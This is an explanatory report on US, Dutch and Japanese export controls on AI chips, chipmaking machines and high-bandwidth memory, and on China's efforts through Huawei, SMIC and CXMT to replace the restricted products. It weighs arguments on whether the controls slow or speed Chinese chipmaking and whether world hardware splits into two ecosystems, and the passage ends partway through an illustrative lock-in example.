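# China's replacement of restricted Western chips, and whether the world's chip hardware splits in two

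## How AI chips are made and what the export controls restrict

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them since 2019, and to the memory those chips need since 2024. The Netherlands and Japan have added their own controls on the machines. Chinese firms have responded by building substitutes. The most important of these firms are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips for other companies, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones and also designs chips.

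Analysts disagree about whether the export controls slow Chinese chipmaking or speed it up, and about whether the world will end up with separate Chinese and Western hardware ecosystems. A hardware ecosystem is chips together with the tools, parts, standards, software and customers that work with them. Both questions depend on how chips are made, because a chip can be Chinese in one respect and foreign in another.

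### From a design to a working accelerator

The most important product here is the AI accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the world market, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese rival. The basic job of both is to multiply large grids of numbers very quickly.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers describe what a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, works the same way. The designer sends the finished layout as a computer file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei's is now SMIC.

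The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines lay down a thin film and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then projects one layer of the design onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film beneath. The foundry repeats this cycle, with inspections in between, for months until the transistors and their wiring are complete. The usual measure of its capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month.

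The wavelength of a lithography machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese foundries therefore print their finest layers with DUV machines and multi-patterning, which forms one layer in several steps to get finer features than a single exposure can print.

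A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now only labels, and one company's 7nm may differ from another's. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and usually uses less energy per calculation. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022, on a 5nm-class process. SMIC calls its second and third 7nm-class processes N+2 and N+3.

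The factory tests the finished wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so a wafer holds only about sixty of them. Some dies will have fatal defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield matters as much as capacity because at a yield of 50 percent, each working die costs twice what it would if all of them worked. Yield is lower for large dies because each has more area where a defect can land.

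The memory in AI chips is made in different factories from the processors. An accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. China's main hope for a domestic supply is CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in these stacks.

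A packaging plant mounts the logic die, which does the calculating, next to the HBM stacks on a base with very fine wiring. The H100 has one logic die and five working stacks. Some other accelerators have two or more logic dies per package, so the number of dies can't be read as the number of chips. Packaging also reduces yield a second time, because a bad joint can waste a good die along with expensive memory.

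AI chips also need software to be useful. Programs use Nvidia's chips through tools and libraries called CUDA and Huawei's Ascend chips through a similar set called CANN, and code that engineers have tuned for CUDA won't run on an Ascend without changes. Comparisons of national computing power usually leave out software. Their common unit, the H100-equivalent, is the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, so it doesn't account for memory or networking either.

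| Step | Western supply chain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment |
| Other factory machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
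| Packaging | TSMC, Amkor | SJ Semiconductor, JCET |
| Programming software | CUDA | CANN |

In this debate, "Western" loosely includes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A name in the right-hand column means only that a Chinese firm works on that step. The firm may not match its foreign rivals.

Substitution, the replacement of a restricted foreign product with a Chinese one, can apply to a chip's design, its manufacture, its memory or the machines used to make it. Only the design of Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, was Chinese. TSMC made the logic die, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also foreign. Moving the die to SMIC makes the manufacture Chinese too, but SMIC prints it on foreign machines, made by ASML.

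### The legal basis, and the case of Huawei

The American controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require export licenses for national security and foreign policy reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and handles license applications. For most of the exports discussed below, its policy is a "presumption of denial", so applicants can expect a refusal, although a license requirement is not formally a ban.

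One instrument is the Entity List, a register of organizations that the government has reasonable cause to consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed organization with goods covered by the regulations needs a license. Officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The government added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, on May 16, 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the listing in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) by citing a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei of, among other things, supplying Iran in breach of American sanctions. Secretary Wilbur Ross stated a broader aim in the announcement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019), saying that the listing would keep foreign-owned entities from using American technology in ways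 that could undermine national security or foreign policy.

The listing covered American goods and foreign goods with enough controlled American content, but TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips in Taiwan. Washington closed this gap with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which already extended American jurisdiction to certain items made abroad if they were the "direct product" of American technology or software. The new version, written for Huawei, took effect on May 15, 2020, and was published on May 19 (Federal Register, 2020). It applied American law to chips that Huawei designed with specified EDA software, and to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs on equipment derived from American technology. Every advanced foundry needed such equipment, so TSMC had to stop making HiSilicon's chips, though wafers already in production could ship until mid-September.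 The rule's text describes its aim only in general terms, as promoting American national security and foreign policy interests.

Huawei could still buy ready-made chips that other companies had designed. From August 17, 2020, a wider version of the rule covered foreign-made items if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user, or if the items would go into Huawei's products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) listed another 38 affiliates at the same time, many of them in cloud computing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, the purpose was to stop Huawei from getting around the controls through components that others made with American technology.

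### Finished chips

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the main chip controls from particular companies to all of China. From October 21, any seller needed a license to send China a chip above certain performance limits, or a computer containing one, and a new foreign direct product rule covered chips from foreign factories. Another control covered parts for Chinese supercomputers. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance.

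The 2022 control covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China, the A800 and H800, that were legal because their connections were slower. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that officials thought such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. The revision of October 17, 2023, therefore removed connection speed as a criterion and defined the limits by two other measures.

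Total processing performance is, in effect, the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 comes to about 15,800. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters, so the A100, at 826 square millimeters, scores about 6.0. A data-center chip needs a full license for China in either of two cases:

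- its total processing performance is 4,800 or more;
- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones. Lowering the performance limit to 1,600 would also have done this, but it would have restricted gaming cards and obsolete data-center chips, which nobody wanted to control. Density distinguishes those chips from the ones the rule targets because it roughly tracks how advanced the manufacturing process is. CSET notes that a manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by splitting a design into small dies or spreading it over a circuit board, since the rule counts everything on the board together. Chips just below the limits and the fastest gaming chips face lighter controls. The exporter notifies the government, which has 25 days to decide whether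 to require a license.

The revision also required licenses for sales to many more countries, and for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) describes the aim as keeping the 2022 controls effective, closing loopholes, and restricting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips of military importance. Chinese firms could still rent computing power from foreign cloud companies. Rules from 2025 on addressed these rentals and set new terms for chip sales.

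### Foundry services

A ban on buying finished chips achieves little if a Chinese company can send its own design to Taiwan and have an equivalent chip made there. The October 2022 controls therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centers, the processor designer Phytium and the AI company SenseTime. They also required a license to send the design files of controlled chips out of China if the designer had used American software.

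Enforcement depended heavily on customers' honesty because, according to CSET, foundries could not calculate a chip's performance from the design file and relied on what the customer told them. The October 2023 rule added a cruder test: foundries had to investigate any design that would have more than 50 billion transistors and use HBM. The US government also added two Chinese designers of advanced chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to its trade restriction list, so that any foundry would need a license to supply them.

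In January 2025 a further rule shifted the burden of proof. It presumes that a logic chip made on a 16nm-class process or better is controlled unless someone the government trusts shows otherwise, such as an approved designer or an approved packaging company that confirms the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company can check the finished product, whereas a foundry that sells bare dies may never see what a customer combines them into. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary that the rule is meant to protect national security and to help foundries and packaging companies comply with the existing controls.

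### Machines and design software

All these measures leave China free to make the chips itself, so the controls on chipmaking machines matter a great deal to whether it can replace Western chips. The machine controls began with SMIC. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security listed SMIC and ten related firms from December 18, 2020. It cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to military needs, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military companies. The bureau wanted to keep technology for advanced chips from supporting China's military modernization. SMIC was mostly making older chips at the time. A Commerce official called the listing "a forward-looking technology redline" and said that SMIC would certainly need American tools to produce chips at 10 nanometers and below,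 according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nanometers and below, including EUV machines. Officials were to judge everything else case by case. This wording left a lot of room for exports, because many machines are not unique to any one node. For example, a DUV scanner that prints 28nm chips can also print 7nm chips with multi-patterning.

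The October 2022 rule was far broader, and its machine controls had three parts. The first required licenses for a list of specified machines. The second required them for any item under American jurisdiction if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, defined as logic chips of the 16nm or 14nm class and below, DRAM at 18nm or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The third required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license to support such production, even by servicing a foreign machine that contained nothing American. Factories in China with American or allied owners got case-by-case review instead of the usual presumption of denial. The rule's stated aim was to limit China's ability to obtain the means of making chips for military and other harmful uses, and it described China's ability to produce advanced chips at home as contrary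 to American interests.

American companies do not make every important machine, so without allied controls Chinese factories could have bought more from ASML or Tokyo Electron. On July 23, 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The measure does not name China, but China is not among the 42 countries and regions that get easier treatment, and the government said the purpose was to prevent military use. The Netherlands had already declined in 2019 to renew a license for sending an EUV machine to China. From September 1, 2023, a Dutch ministerial regulation under the European Union's dual-use rules also required licenses for ASML's better immersion DUV scanners, which sharpen the image by putting water between lens and wafer, and for some deposition machines. The government extended the requirement to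 two older scanner models in September 2024, and in January 2025 it announced that more measuring and inspection equipment would follow in April. Dutch ministers cited national security, in particular the risk that Dutch machines would help make chips for advanced weapons.

In October 2023, the United States restricted more types of chipmaking machine and extended its license requirements to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, aiming to limit China's military modernization and its capacity for human rights abuses. In the next package, issued on December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the direct product approach to the machines themselves. A machine from a third country can now need an American license because it, or a chip inside it, was made using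 American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own controls, are exempt. The rule also clarified that license keys for controlled software, including EDA programs, need the same export permission as the software. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Two New Rules* counts 140 additions to the Entity List in the same package. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) lists certain SMIC affiliates and the memory makers SwaySure and Fujian Jinhua among the firms affected.

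The December 2024 package was unusually explicit about trying to stop China from developing its own substitutes for restricted technology. Officials spoke of "constraining the PRC's ability to indigenize the most advanced technologies", and the rule cites China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, including its funding of domestic toolmakers, as a reason for new controls. Military use was still a concern, but preventing substitution was now a declared goal in its own right, so Chinese firms' progress in developing substitutes is a fair measure of whether the policy works.

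### Memory

Before December 2024, a Chinese company could legally buy HBM separately and mount it beside its own logic die, as long as no other restriction applied to the buyer. The new rule requires a license for HBM with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of stack area, a limit that every type then in production exceeded. A direct product rule extends this requirement to stacks from South Korea. Companies had to comply by December 31, 2024. The stated aim was to deny China the memory that advanced AI models and supercomputers need, and thereby the military, cyber and surveillance uses of those systems.

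The controls on machines also affect Chinese memory makers, since the 2022 rule covers factories that make advanced DRAM. The United States did not add CXMT, the firm most likely to supply Chinese HBM, to the Entity List in December 2024, so the company could still buy foreign machines for its less advanced production lines.

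## Do the controls hold Chinese chipmaking back or speed it up? The two cases

People disagree about whether the controls prevent substitution, as Washington now intends, or encourage it. The slowdown case is that a Chinese chipmaker without foreign machines, foundries and memory falls further behind every year, however hard it works. The acceleration case is that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they could never have won in open competition, and that American firms will lose the Chinese market for good.

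### The slowdown case

The argument has four premises:

1. AI chips improve quickly, and the improvements build on one another. TSMC pays for each new process with sales from the last one, and its engineers start from what they have already learned.
2. A company that can't buy EUV machines, use TSMC or import HBM can't follow. Money and effort help it get more out of an old process but don't give it a new one.
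3. The company can't compensate by making more chips, because the same restrictions limit how many it can make.
4. Most of China's success so far came through gaps in the controls, which governments can close.

If all four hold, the gap widens for as long as the controls last, and the sensible policy is to enforce and extend them.

Chris McGuire quantified this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) by comparing the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the total processing performance of Huawei's, and the roadmaps implied that this would rise to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing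 power than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. McGuire attributes this to manufacturing limits. SMIC can't get past 7nm-class processes without machines it isn't allowed to buy, and the 910C was already among the most powerful chips ever made at that node, which Nvidia last used for the A100, from 2020.

Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers. To test it, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of those chips would be only 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would fall further behind even while making about 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2027, because each Nvidia chip would be so much more powerful.

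These figures come from advertised specifications and assumed production, and they cover only two companies. McGuire thinks adding Google on one side and smaller Chinese designers on the other would make the American lead look larger. But he compares whole packages, and Nvidia has been putting more dies into each one. Its 2027 design, as announced in March 2025, joins four large dies, so the gap per die is much smaller than seventeen times.

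David Feith (2026) of the Hudson Institute updated the comparison for the Senate Banking Committee in June, putting Nvidia's lead at five to eight times. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on the market for three months and still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That is close to what McGuire expected, but both figures are estimates, and nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips.

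Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has explained why the gap would matter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had misunderstood the effect of efficiency. Models get steadily better as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. When someone finds a way to train a given model for half the price, companies spend the same money as before on a better model, so chips stay just as valuable. Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He believed only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting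 that many.

He still held this view in July 2026, when he wrote in a statement for Anthropic that China has limited production capacity and so "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He also conceded that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American models. A large lead in computing power can therefore produce a fairly small lead in models. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so the policy he recommends also suits its business.

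The fourth premise, about enforcement, has good support. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The 910C uses two dies, so the 400,000 chips in his main estimate for 2025 would have needed about 800,000 dies. Huawei could have taken all of them from its TSMC stock, so strong Ascend sales that year are weak evidence that SMIC can make the chips. DeepSeek relied on foreign hardware too. Amodei cites reports that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Some were models still legal to export to China, some had probably arrived before the US banned them, and some were probably smuggled.

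Amodei took comfort in how much harder it is to hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth of chips than one billion. But in November 2026, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Trump administration has said should not go to China, turned up in a Shanghai data center, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting its chips to China. In nearly twelve hours before House members on December 1, he answered most questions with "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

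Supporters of the controls treat such lapses as a reason to try harder, but the lapses are also a reason to doubt the forecast. If governments keep leaving gaps, the effect of perfect controls on China matters less than the effect of imperfect ones. Feith himself complains that the administration hasn't carried out its own declared policy, which includes tighter limits on machines and their parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the controls but expects less of them. According to its paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, success requires preventing both large-scale smuggling and a viable alternative from Huawei and SMIC, and the controls can at best slow China down on both.

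### The acceleration case

The opposing argument starts from what Chinese companies did when they had a choice:

1. The Chinese government has long wanted a domestic chip industry, but Chinese companies bought foreign chips because they were better.
2. The controls took that choice away and gave domestic suppliers guaranteed customers.
3. Customers bring revenue, fault reports and software written for the supplier's chips. Chipmakers also learn by producing in volume. Subsidies alone never bought any of this.
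4. Companies that have rebuilt their software and data centers around domestic chips have little reason to switch back, while foreign suppliers lose revenue that would have paid for their next products.

The conclusion is that Chinese suppliers catch up and foreign ones lose the market permanently, then face stronger competitors elsewhere.

Huang is the best-known proponent of this view. At a technology forum in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls "a failure" and said they had given talented local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's market share had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent since Biden took office. Huang said companies that can't get the best chips will use the second best (also reported by DW). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, similarly argued in 2025 that sales of Nvidia's weaker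 H20 chip would deny Huawei a captive market in which to grow.

By December 2026 Huang was talking about world markets as well. In his statement to two House committees, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he left out the warning about Huawei and told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

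One weakness of the 5G comparison is that Huawei built its position in mobile networks while it could still order chips from TSMC and buy American parts. In AI, it has a protected market but without those suppliers. Amodei objects to the comparison for another reason. He told Bloomberg, in an interview covered by Analytics India Magazine, that AI is far more powerful than telecoms equipment, which makes spreading American technology abroad riskier.

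Some people who don't sell chips also argue that the controls speed China up. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, argues that the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency, while Chinese companies were willing to buy from American firms. By cutting those companies off, he says, Washington helps Beijing get what it wanted. He also thinks a few large American companies have lobbied for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competition. An analysis in Tech Policy Press identifies Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls. Shielded from foreign rivals and with demand growing at home, Huawei has spent more on research, raised production and improved its chips, and its executives have acknowledged that American policy played a part.

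The last premise is that the controls hurt American firms. When the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. ITIF (2025) pointed to the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia took. This would be a serious problem if Nvidia had chips left over, but McGuire notes that the company can now barely meet American demand, although it earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. It can therefore sell in the United States the chips it doesn't sell in China. The lost Chinese sales would hurt more if the AI boom ended.

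Chinese analysts are often more cautious than Huang. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Another expert it quotes, Xiang Ligang, says the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models "could persist for quite some time". He names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, which is essentially McGuire's second premise.

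It is also unclear how extra customers help a company that can't fill its existing orders, which is a problem for the argument that the controls speed China up. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that McGuire cites, estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. A company in that position sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. The best reply is that protection can raise future supply even when it does little for current sales. A Chinese memory maker or toolmaker needs years to develop a product and will invest more if it is confident that foreign competitors won't come back.

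Advocates of selling chips to China weaken their case when they also claim that China has already caught up. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* lists that claim among its opponents' arguments. Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* challenges. If Chinese chips were already as good as American ones, American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. Huang's argument is strongest if Huawei is well behind and still improving.

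### How both can be true

The two cases conflict less than their proponents suggest. News reports often present them together. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cited experts who said that tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term, which gave Beijing more reason to develop its own.

A small calculation shows how this could play out. Suppose the controls cut Chinese chip output to a fraction *f* of what it would otherwise have been, but also make it grow faster, so that each year it gains on the no-controls path by a factor *r*. Output catches up with that path after *t* years, when

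*f* × *r*^*t* = 1, or *t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r*).

If the controls cut output to a quarter and raise annual growth from 50 percent to 80 percent, then *r* is 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 and *t* is about 7.6 years. Until then, China has fewer chips than it would have had without the controls, and afterwards it has more. If growth rises to 100 percent instead of 80, the crossover comes in under five years. If the controls don't raise growth at all, China never catches up to where it would have been. These inputs are invented, and real growth rates would change over time, but people judging the same policy in year three and year ten could reach opposite conclusions.

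How much it matters when China catches up depends on how one expects AI to develop, so better data on Chinese factories would not settle this part of the dispute. Amodei thinks AI systems may soon help build better AI systems, so a temporary lead could become lasting. A Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s might then be too late. Mueller denies that there is a race or a finish line, and expects market shares to rise and fall as they have in computing for decades. He therefore sees little value in a few years' delay and considers losing a large market expensive.

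The two sides also tend to have different controls in mind. Huang's argument is about sales of finished chips, since those compete with Huawei's. It gives no reason to sell China EUV machines, which would help Huawei's suppliers directly. McGuire's forecast depends mostly on the machine controls, because they hold SMIC at 7nm. A government could accept Huang's reasoning about chips and McGuire's about machines, and so sell China only the chips. Amodei would still object that the chips would help Chinese companies train better models.

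### What China was doing before the controls, and what it would have done without them

Anyone who says the controls sped China up is comparing the present with a world without them. The best available guide to that world is Chinese policy before 2019, when the government had ambitious goals but disappointing results.

Beijing was clearly going to spend heavily on chips with or without American controls. The State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for a national chip industry in June 2014. That September the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) in its first phase. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, aimed for domestic sources to meet 40 percent of Chinese industry's need for core components and materials by 2020, and 70 percent by 2025.

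The subsidies did not make China self-sufficient in chips. In 2020 Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 percent, by value, of the chips the country used. SMIC began volume production at 14nm in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a comparable node. A Wuhan foundry called HSMC, founded in 2017 with plans to invest about $20 billion, collapsed without producing chips commercially. Huawei, the customer SMIC could have learned the most from, sent its best designs to Taiwan for manufacture. These facts support the first premise of the acceleration case, since domestic suppliers had subsidies but few demanding buyers.

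It is also unclear exactly when the pressure began. In April 2018, a year before the Huawei listing, the Commerce Department barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts because it had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only after a deal with Washington that summer. From then on, Chinese firms had reason to fear depending on American parts. The Big Fund's second phase, of about 204 billion yuan, followed in October 2019, and Mueller puts the third, from May 2024, at $47 billion. The rise in funding fits the acceleration case but doesn't prove it, because Beijing might have expanded a favored program anyway.

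Huawei's losses are easier to see. While it had full access to TSMC, its first Ascend 910 used a 7nm-class process, a year before Nvidia's A100 did. Since the 2020 rule ended that access, Nvidia has moved to newer nodes while Huawei's domestic supply has stayed at 7nm-class processes. SMIC also lost an EUV machine it had ordered when the Dutch export license for it lapsed in 2019. Without the controls, Chinese designers would almost certainly have better chips today, though TSMC would be making most of them. The controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips but sped up its switch from foreign to domestic manufacturing, and people who ask whether China has "advanced" often confuse the two.

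On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. He thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. But after Nvidia received licenses for the H200, Chinese restrictions kept it from selling the full amount licensed, according to EconoTimes. Shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending July 26, 2026.

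McGuire seems to have underestimated how much computing power Beijing would give up to protect domestic suppliers. Beijing's willingness to do so also weakens Huang's case, because it suggests that relaxing the controls won't win back the Chinese market. Brookings, the Washington think tank, has concluded that the United States is out of China's AI chip market.

It is harder to say whether Beijing would have closed the market without the controls. For years after Made in China 2025 took effect, the government let companies keep buying from Nvidia, which held about 95 percent of the market. This suggests that the controls provoked the closure. But China had no usable alternative to Nvidia for most of that time, and a government committed to self-sufficiency might have closed the market anyway once it had one. There is stronger evidence that the controls changed how Chinese companies behave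 than that they changed the government's goals.

### Where the two cases make different predictions

Both sides expect China to be behind in 2026, so a snapshot of the gap can't decide between them. The direction and speed of change can, at least in part. The two cases lead to different expectations on five factual questions:

| Question | The slowdown case predicts | The acceleration case predicts |
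|---|---|---|
| Process quality | SMIC stays at or near 7nm-class processes, and each further gain costs more | SMIC reaches denser processes in volume without EUV |
| Volume | Low yield and scarce machines keep output far below demand | Practice raises yield, and output grows faster than that of foreign rivals |
| Tools | Factories still need foreign machines and parts for the hardest steps | Chinese toolmakers take over these steps with orders they could not win before |
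| System performance | Linking many weak chips costs too much power and engineering time | Large Ascend systems do useful work at a price that customers accept |
| Memory | A shortage of HBM leaves finished logic dies unused | CXMT and others supply enough HBM to end the shortage |

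## Will one hardware industry become two? The cases for and against

Even if Chinese firms replace every restricted product, the world may not end up with two hardware industries. People who predict a split can mean any of three things:

- **A supplier split:** Chinese buyers get their chips, machines and parts from Chinese firms, and everyone else gets them from other firms.
- **A product split:** software or parts made for one side's hardware don't work with the other side's.
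- **A customer split:** each country buys from one side only, because governments keep the other side's products out.

The hardware industry can split in one way without splitting in others. Intel and AMD are separate suppliers of processors that run the same programs. Google's and Nvidia's AI accelerators need different software, but TSMC makes both. Nvidia designed the H20 only for Chinese customers, but the chip still runs CUDA.

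The consultancy BCG (2026) expects a product split. It argues that the United States and China are each building AI technology to depend less on the other, so their systems are becoming incompatible. But the two countries could depend less on each other and still have compatible systems. For example, a Chinese chip that ran CUDA programs would let buyers stop relying on Nvidia without rewriting their software.

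### Why the industry might split

The US and Chinese governments now both treat dependence on the other as a danger. Washington tries to stop China from making substitutes for Western chips, and Beijing has held back purchases of Nvidia's chips to protect the Chinese firms that make those substitutes. Zhang (2026), writing for an Australian research institute, describes DeepSeek's V4 model as part of Beijing's push for self-sufficiency in everything from AI models to chips.

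The United States and China are also recruiting other countries, which could split chip customers between them. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July 2026, and it had 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials drafted a letter that month telling 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement that they couldn't also join China's framework.

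So far these are mostly declarations. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that the American one is non-binding and contains no new chip policy. Singapore, a founding member, can't give up Chinese AI models without harming its economy, according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026). Wong, Babic and Ilovski think Southeast Asian countries can still deal with both sides (*ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, 2026).

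China also has enough customers to support a second platform. It bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, or 24 percent of world sales, according to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025). Chinese chip firms earned only $28 billion worldwide that year, so their home market alone could support an industry several times larger. These figures cover every kind of chip, and AI accelerators are much harder to replace than most.

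### How a forced move can become permanent

A temporary ban on sales could cause a lasting product split through what economists call lock-in:

1. A company that buys accelerators writes software for them and trains its engineers to use them. If it changes supplier, it has to redo some of this work.
2. The company keeps adding software, so leaving costs more each year.
3. A platform with many users attracts more code libraries, bug fixes and trained staff, which gives newcomers a reason to choose it too.
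4. These costs normally favor the established supplier, Nvidia. But if a government stops Nvidia's sales, customers have to move, and they start building up the same costs on the new platform.
5. When sales resume, going back may cost more than it saves.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a Chinese company can get the computing it needs for $100 million a year on Nvidia's chips or $120 million a year on Huawei's, which are weaker, so it needs more of them. It stays with Nvidia. Then Washington bans the sales, and the company moves to Huawei. Each year its engineers write new software for Huawei's chips, and converting that year's software to run on Nvidia's would cost $20 million.

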